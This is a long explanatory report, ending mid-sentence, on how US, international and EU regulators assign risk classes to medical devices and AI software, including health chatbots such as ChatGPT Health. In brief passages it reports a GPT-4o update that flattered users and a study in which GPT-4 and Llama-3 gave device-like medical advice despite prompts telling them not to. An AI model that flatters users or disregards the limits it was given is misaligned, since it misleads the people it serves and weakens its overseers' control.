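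Correction should have been easy in both cases because the device had a name and one main purpose, a trained surgeon was present when it failed, and manufacturers were legally required to report serious injuries. Even so, reports probably missed most of the harm. Lenzer cites an old estimate by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that 99% of harmful events involving devices never reached the FDA. A patient who acts on a chatbot's false reassurance may never learn that the answer was wrong, so a regulator should expect even fewer reports.

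### What happened after the FDA lowered a class

Leaving a device in too high a class can also keep useful products off the market. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) tried to measure this effect by comparing device types before and after the FDA lowered their class. He also compared them with similar types whose class had stayed the same, to account for general trends in medicine.

When the FDA moved a device type from Class III to Class II, patents and new device submissions rose by 140% to 315%. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600%, from a low base of one new company per device type every ten years. Small and inexperienced firms responded most, perhaps because the cost of premarket approval had kept them out. Prices of the related medical procedures changed little.

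For this group, Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths, but his preferred comparison suggests a meaningful rise in hospitalisations. The analysis covers only 12 device types, so a real increase in harm could easily go undetected. Matthew Fiedler, an economist at Brookings, called these safety results somewhat noisy, with mixed signs (Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*).

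After devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61% to 71% compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected, and the prices of related procedures fell by 32%. His main explanation is that manufacturers could no longer cite their compliance with FDA review as a defence in court, so they had more reason to fear lawsuits. Two findings support this. Safety improved more at large companies, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. And when the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that had already lost the defence, safety did not change.

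These results don't show that lowering a device's class is safe in general. The FDA chose device types with relatively good safety records, and Rogers says his estimates apply only to devices of that kind. Reports of harm are also an imperfect measure of safety, although he argues that changes in reporting can't explain the main result.

He also estimated that moving a device type from Class III to Class II stops making safety worse once the type has been on the market for about 30 years. More than 80% of today's Class III types are older than that. The estimate comes from a small sample, and in one version of the analysis the link with age was only marginally significant. The 30-year threshold would be of little use for AI because it assumes that a device stays roughly the same while companies and regulators gradually discover how it can fail. ChatGPT, released in 2022, would reach the threshold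 in 2052 and would have changed substantially many times by then.

### Good first decisions or slow correction?

A low rate of change could mean that the FDA is usually right or that it rarely checks. The best evidence that it is usually right comes from the 2014–2015 review, in which staff re-examined high-risk codes with years of extra data and saw no reason to change about 70% of those in the first results. De Novo also corrects many of the default's errors before a device reaches the market. Because the FDA puts a device with a new purpose into a new type, old classes don't need to change every time technology does.

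The evidence that the FDA corrects classes slowly is stronger, because it comes from cases where the FDA itself thought a change was needed. The agency took 43 years to settle the classes of the devices from 1976, and most of the devices it named in 2015 as candidates for a change are still in the same class. Rogers gives the example of soft contact lenses, which took nearly a decade to move to a lower class in 1994, largely because the FDA depended on data that belonged to the manufacturers. In the 2018 law journal article *Changing Our Minds*, Powell calls the FDA's use of its power to reclassify devices "infrequent, untimely, and unpredictable".

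Powell proposes that the FDA review devices on a regular timetable, adopt a clear standard for reclassification, rely more on independent panels and be more willing to reverse faulty decisions. The 2014–2015 review covered roughly 200 codes in just under two years. At that pace, reviewing all 7,075 would take almost 70 years. Most codes would need much less work than a heart valve, but the FDA would still have to set priorities, and the 17 remaining candidates stalled on a short list of priorities.

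A numerical rule can be much faster. In the 1990s, after Congress ordered a review, the FDA moved a large group of device types from Class II to Class I by checking which fell below a cutoff for reported harm. Mooghali and colleagues' proposed threshold for recalls would work similarly, but would move devices to a higher class. A threshold's reliability depends on the quality of the reports, though, and one for staplers based on the public database would have missed more than half of them.

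## How is software classified when it keeps changing?

Device classes suit products that stay the same. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. But a software company can change its code every week, and users can put the product to new uses even when the code stays the same. Regulators have handled code changes fairly well, but they have had much more trouble with new uses.

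### A grid for medical software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published *Software as a Medical Device*, which classifies software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. It sorts the software into four categories based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries in the patient's care. Category IV has the highest impact on patients and Category I the lowest.

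| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software is classed as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It is classed as driving care if it helps a person choose the next test or treatment, or picks up early signs of disease. It is classed as informing care if it sets out options or gathers information that won't prompt action soon.

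A condition is critical if a fast or accurate diagnosis is vital to prevent death or lasting disability, or if the patients are fragile, as children may be. A serious condition progresses moderately, is often curable and usually leaves time to notice a mistake. A non-serious one develops slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

The software's category is based on a "definition statement" in which the maker describes the software's purpose. If the statement covers several conditions, the software gets the highest category that any of them would give. The maker has to reconsider the category when a change to the software changes the statement. Other updates don't affect the category, even if they make the software less accurate. The strength of the clinical evidence and the transparency of the software's workings don't affect it either, although the IMDRF considers both relevant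 to safety.

The grid has no legal force, and each country keeps its own classes. The IMDRF called the framework a step towards a common vocabulary. A follow-up document (IMDRF, 2025) added a longer list of software features that makers should examine for specific hazards.

### One lab result, four categories

Suppose the patient from the earlier example uploads a kidney test result to a chatbot. The IMDRF framework's examples include software that combines test results to recommend diagnoses, for instance on kidney function or anaemia. The framework puts that software in Category II because it drives care in a serious condition. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, however, the framework treats the condition as critical. The category therefore depends on who uses the software as well as what they use it for.

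| Question about the kidney test | Role of the answer | A doctor asks | A patient asks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does this test measure?" | Informs care | I | II |
| "Which test should come next?" | Drives care | II | III |
| "Is this kidney disease?" | Diagnoses | III | IV |

The same model and the same lab result can fall into any of the four categories. The most natural question, "What do these numbers mean?", has no fixed category because an answer that explains the normal range informs care, while one that names a disease is a diagnosis. The patient doesn't choose which answer the model gives, and the maker may not know in advance.

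If a maker claimed all three uses, the IMDRF's rules would put the whole product in the highest category. The framework covers only software with a medical purpose, so a product whose maker claimed no such purpose would get no category.

Specialists can also disagree about a single, well-defined program. One of the IMDRF's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. The framework puts it in Category II on the grounds that the treatment is not normally time-critical. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes almost the same program but concludes that it supports time-critical decisions. If patients use the program without professional support, the IMDRF's rule for lay users would move it to Category III.

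### Europe's Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. For Class IIa and above, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses the product before sale. Makers of most Class I software can themselves declare that it meets the requirements.

Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that only monitors the body is in Class IIa, or in Class IIb if a change in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

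The next table compares the two schemes. The programs and their international categories come from the IMDRF's examples, and the EU classes follow from the wording of Rule 11.

| Software | International category | EU class |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses brain scans to tell a clot from a bleed in acute stroke | IV | III |
| Analyses heart rate to help a clinician diagnose an irregular rhythm | II | IIa, or IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm |
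| Lets people assess their own hearing loss | I | IIa |
| Uses breathing measurements and a symptom diary to anticipate asthma attacks | I | IIa or higher |

The schemes classify the most dangerous software similarly but differ on the rest. Rule 11 classifies software by the worst result of a wrong decision, and its text has no separate scale for how much the software contributes to that decision. A strict reader could put the asthma program in Class III because a missed attack can kill, whereas the IMDRF put it in the lowest category because it only gathers information. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) notes that Rule 11 has pushed most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own illness, above Class I.

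A chatbot sold for reading lab results might not come under Rule 11. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), software that analyses data from blood or tissue samples comes under the EU's separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which has its own four classes. The same chatbot could therefore come under different laws when one patient uploads a blood test and another describes a rash.

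The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives from all the member states, publishes non-binding guidance on these rules. It revised the guidance in June 2025 as *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). According to *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance* (Sobande, 2025), the revision brought AI explicitly into scope but made no substantive changes. NSF's *MDCG 2019-11 Rev. 1* (2025) highlights new advice on disease-prevention software and a stronger emphasis on stating the intended purpose precisely. Classification, according to OpenRegulatory, depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, and hardly at all on how it works. One new sentence in a product's advertising may therefore raise its class, even though the company can replace the whole model inside it without affecting its class.

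In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Rule 11 as part of a wider simplification of device law. The change could put significantly more software in Class I, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and to stop software from being classified too high. The proposal was still going through the European Parliament on 11 March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Because Rule 11 is part of the regulation, the existing rule applies until the Parliament and the member states' governments have both adopted a new text.

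### Software that US law leaves out

US law excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, so it never gets a risk class. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for running a health care facility, keeping patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. It also excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients.

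Decision support has to meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms or published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

A lab value in a patient's record counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a signal. Software that reads the blood glucose results of someone with prediabetes and lists possible next steps for a doctor is therefore not a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk kinds. US law and the international grid both treat software more strictly when its output reaches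 patients without going through a professional.

The fourth condition is hard for many AI products to meet. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the suggestion or judge whether the training cases resemble the patient.

Congress also let the FDA bring excluded decision support software under device rules. The agency does this by issuing an order, after a period for public comment, finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This power is useful against harms that nobody expected in 2016, but the FDA has to learn of them first, and makers of excluded software don't have the device makers' duty to report them.

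### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance on decision support and on general wellness products. It had previously treated decision support software as outside the device definition only if the software gave professionals a list of options. According to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics said this forced developers to invent alternatives even where medical guidelines clearly supported one treatment. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

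The period a prediction covers can determine whether the change applies. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test benefits from the change. The same program remains subject to FDA oversight if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, because a doctor would have too little time to question the result.

The other document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle. It now lets wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin count as wellness products, if the maker offers the figures only for wellness and does not present them as a substitute for a medical device. The FDA's 2025 warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, had left companies confused about which claims they could make, according to Mondaq's *Digital health policy*.

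The maker's wording matters here too. The maker of a program that tracks sleep and exercise can claim that these habits may help people live well with anxiety. If it claims that the program helps treat an anxiety disorder, the program is no longer a wellness product. Under the guidance, classification also depends on what the product does, so an app that tells users to change their medication does not qualify just because it is advertised carefully.

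Neither document changed any device's class, so neither appears in the FDA's count of reclassifications, although together they may affect more products than a typical year of formal changes. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the FDA issued both without first asking for public comment. Guidance lets an agency keep up with software, but it gives outsiders less chance to catch a mistake than formal reclassification does, and a later administration can reverse the policy just as quickly.

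### Approving updates in advance

A company that makes a significant change to a cleared or approved device generally has to apply to the FDA again. For AI software, this could mean a new application after every round of retraining. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. The maker describes its future updates in its original application and, if the FDA accepts the plan, can release them without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance for AI products in August 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

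According to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a predetermined change control plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of a hypothetical program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so the change it describes is retraining the program on images from them. Under the protocol, the maker releases a new version only if it finds at least 90% of the tumours in 1,000 X-rays that radiologists have already checked, with no more false alarms than the previous version. In the impact assessment, the maker considers whether training on images from new scanners could make the program worse on old ones, and adds older images to the test to check.

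All of this depends on a fixed use. The 1,000 X-rays are a good test because everyone agrees on what the program should find in them. Suppose that emergency doctors start using the program to look for broken ribs. The plan doesn't describe that use and has no images with known fractures and no agreed pass mark, so the program could pass every test in the plan while missing most fractures. A longer plan would help only if the maker had thought of broken ribs in advance. A new intended use has to go through De Novo or premarket approval, according to *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA paper for its advisers.

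The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would have raised the same difficulty. A plan could have included a test of how each new version responds to people in distress, but OpenAI might well have omitted that test, because it had underestimated how many users wanted personal advice.

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, adds a complication because it can make a product stray from its intended use without anyone changing the label or deciding to offer a new function. The FDA's 2024 paper describes a hypothetical app in which people enter a herb and a drug to see whether researchers have reported an interaction. The FDA would normally leave such an app alone because it is low-risk. But if the maker adds a generative model without enough controls, the app might start directing patients to a different combination, which amounts to recommending treatment.

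The maker may also not control the model, since many companies build their products on another firm's general-purpose model. The FDA notes that these companies may know little about the model's training data or when it will change. A company cannot promise in advance how it will test changes that it does not make and may not hear about. By November 2024 the FDA had not authorised any device that continues to learn while in use. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that any of them used generative AI.

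### Image analyzers move down after experience

The plans deal with updates to a product whose class stays the same. Regulators can also lower the class of a type of software as they gain experience with it, as they did in 2020 for medical image analyzers. These programs mark areas of a scan that a clinician should look at again. The FDA's order, *Radiology Devices* (2020), moved analyzers for four uses from Class III to Class II: detecting breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays.

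The FDA's reason was that other programs that detect abnormalities in scans were already in Class II, and the evidence suggested that the Class III programs had similar safety profiles, according to RAPS's *FDA classifies three radiology devices*. The agency kept 510(k) review and added special controls, four on design testing and eight on labelling. A similar safety record is a sensible reason to apply similar rules, though it doesn't show how much the software helps doctors find cancer.

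The lower class also made the software easier to update. Makers could now generally handle changes through the 510(k) process instead of the far more demanding premarket approval, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The order applied to software that detects suspicious areas but not to software that diagnoses them, such as a program that calls a lump malignant.

Even this favourable case was slow. The FDA named image analyzers as candidates for Class II in 2015, proposed the change in June 2018 and completed it in January 2020. Few types of software could have better evidence behind them. Each program did one task on a known type of image, a clinician also read the scan, and the FDA could compare the program with similar devices in a lower class. A regulator reviewing a general-purpose chatbot in the same way would need a separate record for each use, such as lab results or job applications,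 and some of those uses might be only months old.

The rules for radiology software may loosen further. The FDA can exempt types of Class II device from 510(k) review, and the Congressional Research Service reports that several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption.

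## What have medical regulators done about general chatbots used for health advice?

Health advice is the closest thing yet to a test of whether an agency can assign a risk level to a general-purpose product. Many people already consult chatbots about their health, and the FDA has fifty years of experience classifying medical products. So far it has not classified general chatbots. Since 2024 it has convened two expert meetings, cleared a diabetes app with a narrow purpose and published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI.

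### General models can give device-like advice

Before the FDA can choose a class for a product, it has to decide whether the product is a medical device. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 would give device-like advice. Their prompts included the FDA's criteria for decision support software that does not count as a device, and told the models to stay within them. Both models still readily gave device-like advice across a range of clinical situations.

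An instruction was therefore not enough to keep a general model from crossing a legal line. A disclaimer in the terms of service should be even less effective, because it is addressed to the user and doesn't change the model's answers.

The study is a weaker guide to what happens today. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and Meta released Llama-3 in 2024, and both have since released newer models. These might refuse more often, or they might give more specific advice, which would make them more like devices. The FDA also relaxed its criteria in January 2026 for software used by health professionals, but not for software that advises patients.

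### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and the company offers it for understanding test results, preparing for appointments and exploring wellness strategies. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This matters because US law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

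Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, both students, argue in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, that the disclaimer doesn't settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA can infer intended use from any relevant source, including what a company knows about actual use and how it designs and distributes the product. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. The new product works from personal records, so its answers look tailored to the patient, unlike a WebMD article. The FDA may claim authority over the product if any of its functions is for diagnosis, even if the others concern only healthy living.

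Martin and Peile also treat the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as a deliberate design choice. This argument is too broad, since it would make any chatbot that discusses a cough a medical device, and perhaps search engines as well. Their case is stronger if it rests on features that OpenAI built for health. A company that invites people to upload lab results and offers to help them understand the results can't easily call diagnosis an unexpected use.

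The best case for OpenAI starts from the same definition, which depends on the maker's intent. The FDA told the commenter who worried about heart pumps that it generally regulates the use indicated by the party offering the device. People have long used medical encyclopedias to diagnose themselves, and nobody treats the publishers as device makers. Explaining a term on a lab report or drafting questions for a doctor is closer to education than to diagnosis. Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, which would cover advice on sleep and exercise. If the FDA counted every use a company could predict, the maker of a general product could never keep it outside medical law.

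OpenAI's stated purpose for its product helps it more than the wellness exclusion does. That exclusion covers only functions unrelated to disease, and a patient who uploads a kidney test is usually worried about disease. The decision-support exclusion doesn't apply either, because it covers only software for health professionals. The dispute is therefore about how much a company's own description should count when the company knows that people use the product differently.

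Martin and Peile mention chatbots giving misleading medical advice nearly half the time, though that rate must depend heavily on the questions. Error rates matter for deciding how strict the rules should be, but not for deciding whether a chatbot is a medical device, since even a perfectly accurate thermometer is a medical device.

If the FDA decided that ChatGPT Health was a device, it would still have to choose a class. The product has no obvious predicate, so it would start in Class III. OpenAI would then have to state an intended use that the FDA could evaluate, unless the agency declined to enforce its rules. The company could instead withdraw the health product and leave people to ask the ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

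### Two expert meetings

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024, on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked for advice on evaluating the devices before sale, managing their risks and monitoring them afterwards. According to RAPS, members debated whether the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that deploy the devices should be accountable. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

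One speaker, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, said local governance was probably more important than national governance because values are often local. That may suit a hospital, which can set up a committee and decide which tools its doctors use, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has no such committee.

AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, then argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient. The American College of Radiology, a doctors' group, wanted the agency to update the routes by which devices reach the market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

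The committee's second meeting, on 6 November 2025, was about mental health. In its briefing document, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA reported that it had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind. Most mental health apps reach the public as wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed, and the agency acknowledged that users may not know the difference.

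The FDA limited the meeting to products intended to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions, or to widen access to mental health professionals. That included "AI therapists" sold for those purposes, but not a general chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to every evening, because its maker claims no such purpose.

### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The decision took 85 days, according to the dates in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 the company announced it had the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. But that same month, the Congressional Research Service found no sign that any authorised AI device used generative AI.

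The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc explains how both statements could be made. It never mentions a language model or generative AI. It describes an app that works in several steps:

1. A doctor sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rules for adjusting them and the target blood glucose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice, text or a connected meter.
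3. The software computes the next dose from the doctor's rules. This step is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.
4. The app passes the instruction to the patient.

The FDA put the app in Class II under the product code for drug dose calculators. That code falls under a regulation named for calculators that predict lung function, which shows how loosely an old category can fit new software. UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin program with the same intended use. The main difference the FDA listed was the range of insulins each supports. The summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead supplied software documentation and studies showing that patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

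The FDA's public record describes UpDoc as an authorised dose calculator, so its authorisation is not evidence that the agency has evaluated a generative model. The claim that UpDoc uses a language model comes from the company. It is plausible, and the law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* describes a language model that handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm that handles the dosing. However, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* treats the link between the company's announcement and this clearance as an assumption, though the company's patent also suggests that link. The FDA's summary for one app cannot rule out a generative component in some other authorised device.

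The conversation can still cause harm even when the dosing rule is fixed. If the software mistakes a patient's spoken "180" for "108", it will apply the doctor's rules correctly to the wrong number. The public summary describes no test specifically for this kind of mistake by a language model.

UpDoc also has a predetermined change control plan, which lets the company add newly approved insulins, more languages and new ways of entering data without filing a new application, as long as the dosing stays deterministic. The plan does not let the app advise on another disease.

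The FDA was able to fit UpDoc into an existing class because the company had limited the app to one disease, on prescription, under a plan that a doctor wrote. The maker of a general chatbot could do the same only with a restricted version, and people could still ask the unrestricted version their other medical questions.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft guidance, and the FDA left open whether its current legal powers cover the ideas discussed. The paper covers only products that already meet the legal definition of a device and in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, according to the law firm Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled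 Medical Devices* (2026).

The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four steps of independence. The table illustrates each step with hypothetical functions for the patient with the kidney test.

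| Step | What the software might do for the patient |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Explains what the test measures |
| Gives information that directs action | Tells the patient to stop taking a painkiller |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares an order for a second test, which a doctor approves |
| Acts on its own | Orders the second test |

The second axis runs from limited to severe. In the FDA's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information. When software acts without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

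The grid resembles the international one for medical software, but the FDA has thought more about conversation. It would judge an answer by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. It would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that functions for patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The FDA would also treat sending everyone to hospital as a failure.

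This is a better basis for rating a chatbot than the maker's description alone, but a product has to be a device before the FDA can place it on the grid. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain in its discussion paper which functions count as devices, match positions on the grid to Classes I, II and III, or specify how much evidence each position would require. ChatGPT Health could rank high on both axes and still be outside the FDA's oversight because of its stated purpose.

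### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for generative devices, similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. It is the agency's most direct response so far to the problem that nobody can list every question users will ask. Medical schools and boards test a doctor's knowledge and judgement on a sample of cases, watch the doctor work under supervision and keep checking afterwards.

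Testing would start outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten abilities that the FDA might examine, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses by weight, performing equally well for people with different dialects, and staying within the device's scope when users push against it. A device that refuses too much would also fail. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, perhaps first by running the device on past patients' questions, or alongside real care with the answers hidden from doctors and patients. Later it could use trained actors or a study with real patients, though the FDA would not require a patient study in every case.

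Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. That standard is workable for a tool with a medical purpose, but good results on a sample of cases may not predict performance elsewhere. Examiners can assume that a doctor who handles difficult heart cases also knows the basics, because doctors learn in roughly the same order, but a language model may have gaps where a doctor would not.

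The scope test would not work for a general chatbot. A tester can check whether a diabetes app refuses to give legal advice, but almost no request is out of scope for a chatbot offered for nearly everything.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Makers could periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations and watch for changes in performance. Innolitics, which is paid to help companies through FDA review, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the model, while monitoring can catch failures that no one predicted.

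The argument is persuasive for software that changes often, but it depends on the FDA acting on what the monitoring finds, and the FDA took most of a decade to do that with surgical staplers. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the ideas for monitoring after sale may require new legal powers, whereas those for review before sale seem to fit existing processes.

### Who answers for the underlying model?

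When a device relies on another company's general-purpose model, the FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients or doctors use it. The device's maker would have to prove that the device works, even if the maker knows little about the model.

The FDA's main idea here is a voluntary master file, through which a developer would give the agency confidential information about its model. With the developer's permission, device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. The FDA would like these files to cover where the training data came from, how the model fails on health questions, how it performs for different groups of patients and whether the developer will give notice of updates. A file would not authorise the model for any use.

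A master file would spare device makers from each investigating the same model, and it would give the FDA information it now lacks. But developers have what the FDA calls "limited incentive to disclose", and the agency asks the public what would make a voluntary file useful. A developer that sells mostly to office workers may not think the medical market is worth the trouble. Device makers with enough bargaining power could instead insist on contracts that keep a model version fixed or require notice of changes, and the FDA also asks about such arrangements.

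The master file concerns models inside declared medical devices, so it would give the FDA no information about a general chatbot that people consult directly for health advice.

### What commenters wanted

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by late 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies. The organisations that commented often supported some version of the grid but disagreed about what should follow from it.

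The most detailed objections came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group whose members include device makers and developers of general models. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports using the two axes to guide risk management and evidence collection, but does not want them to become a new classification system in practice. It also thinks the FDA should decide whether each function is a device before rating its risk.

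The Chamber fairly criticizes the grid because the line between giving information and directing action is not obvious. Two companies could rate similar products differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for correcting them. The Chamber asks for clear criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if a small change in rating brings much heavier duties, companies will design their products around the boundary. Any system of tiers has this problem to some degree, but a general model makes it worse because a slight change in wording can move an answer across the line.

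The Chamber opposes treating functions as riskier simply because patients use them. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is sound, but a general chatbot can perform both functions through the same text box. The Chamber would also replace the idea of general competence with tests of defined tasks. This would produce clearer evidence for a narrow device, but it would again require knowing the tasks in advance.

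ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, endorsed the grid and asked the FDA to compare AI with the care that patients would realistically get without it. In some rural or poor areas, that may mean a six-month wait or no care at all, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't always favor the chatbot. A decent explanation of a test result may help someone with no doctor, but false reassurance can badly harm someone who would otherwise have gone to an emergency department. The risk therefore depends on each patient's alternatives, which a label can't list.

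Groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors have an interest in this outcome, but they are right that an individual clinic can hardly test a language model. It is harder to divide responsibility between the company that sells the device and the company that trained the model inside it.

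The FDA intends to use the comments to develop guidance, which Covington thinks could take months or years. The agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but didn't issue final guidance on planned updates to such devices until December 2024. In the meantime, Covington notes, it made policy case by case, accepting the first update plans as early as 2020. Companies with generative products may likewise have to learn FDA policy from individual decisions such as UpDoc's.

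## How does the EU decide which AI uses are high-risk?

In the EU, the Parliament and the member states' governments have listed the uses of AI that they consider high-risk, in medicine and many other fields. Each company then works out whether its product has one of those uses. This is easy for a program that only sorts CVs, but a general-purpose chatbot can do that and much else on the list, even if its maker never mentions hiring. In May 2026 the European Commission published a draft rule for such products. It goes much further than the FDA has, which is still asking the public which rules should apply to generative AI in medicine.

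### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, a program that tells a clot from a bleed on a brain scan is high-risk because it is a Class III medical device, which a notified body must assess.

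Because this route uses criteria from other laws, a change in those laws can change an AI system's risk level. The Commission's proposal to relax Rule 11 would put more medical software in Class I, where most manufacturers declare conformity themselves. That software would then no longer be high-risk under the AI Act.

The other route is Annex III, which names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
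- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within these areas, the annex lists 25 specific uses, counting each lettered entry separately. Employment, for example, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and essential services include credit scoring. A system used in one of these areas, but not for a listed use, is not high-risk. An example is a program that books interview rooms.

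The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The provider also checks its own compliance for nearly all the uses in Annex III, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

### The exemption a provider can claim

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must apply:

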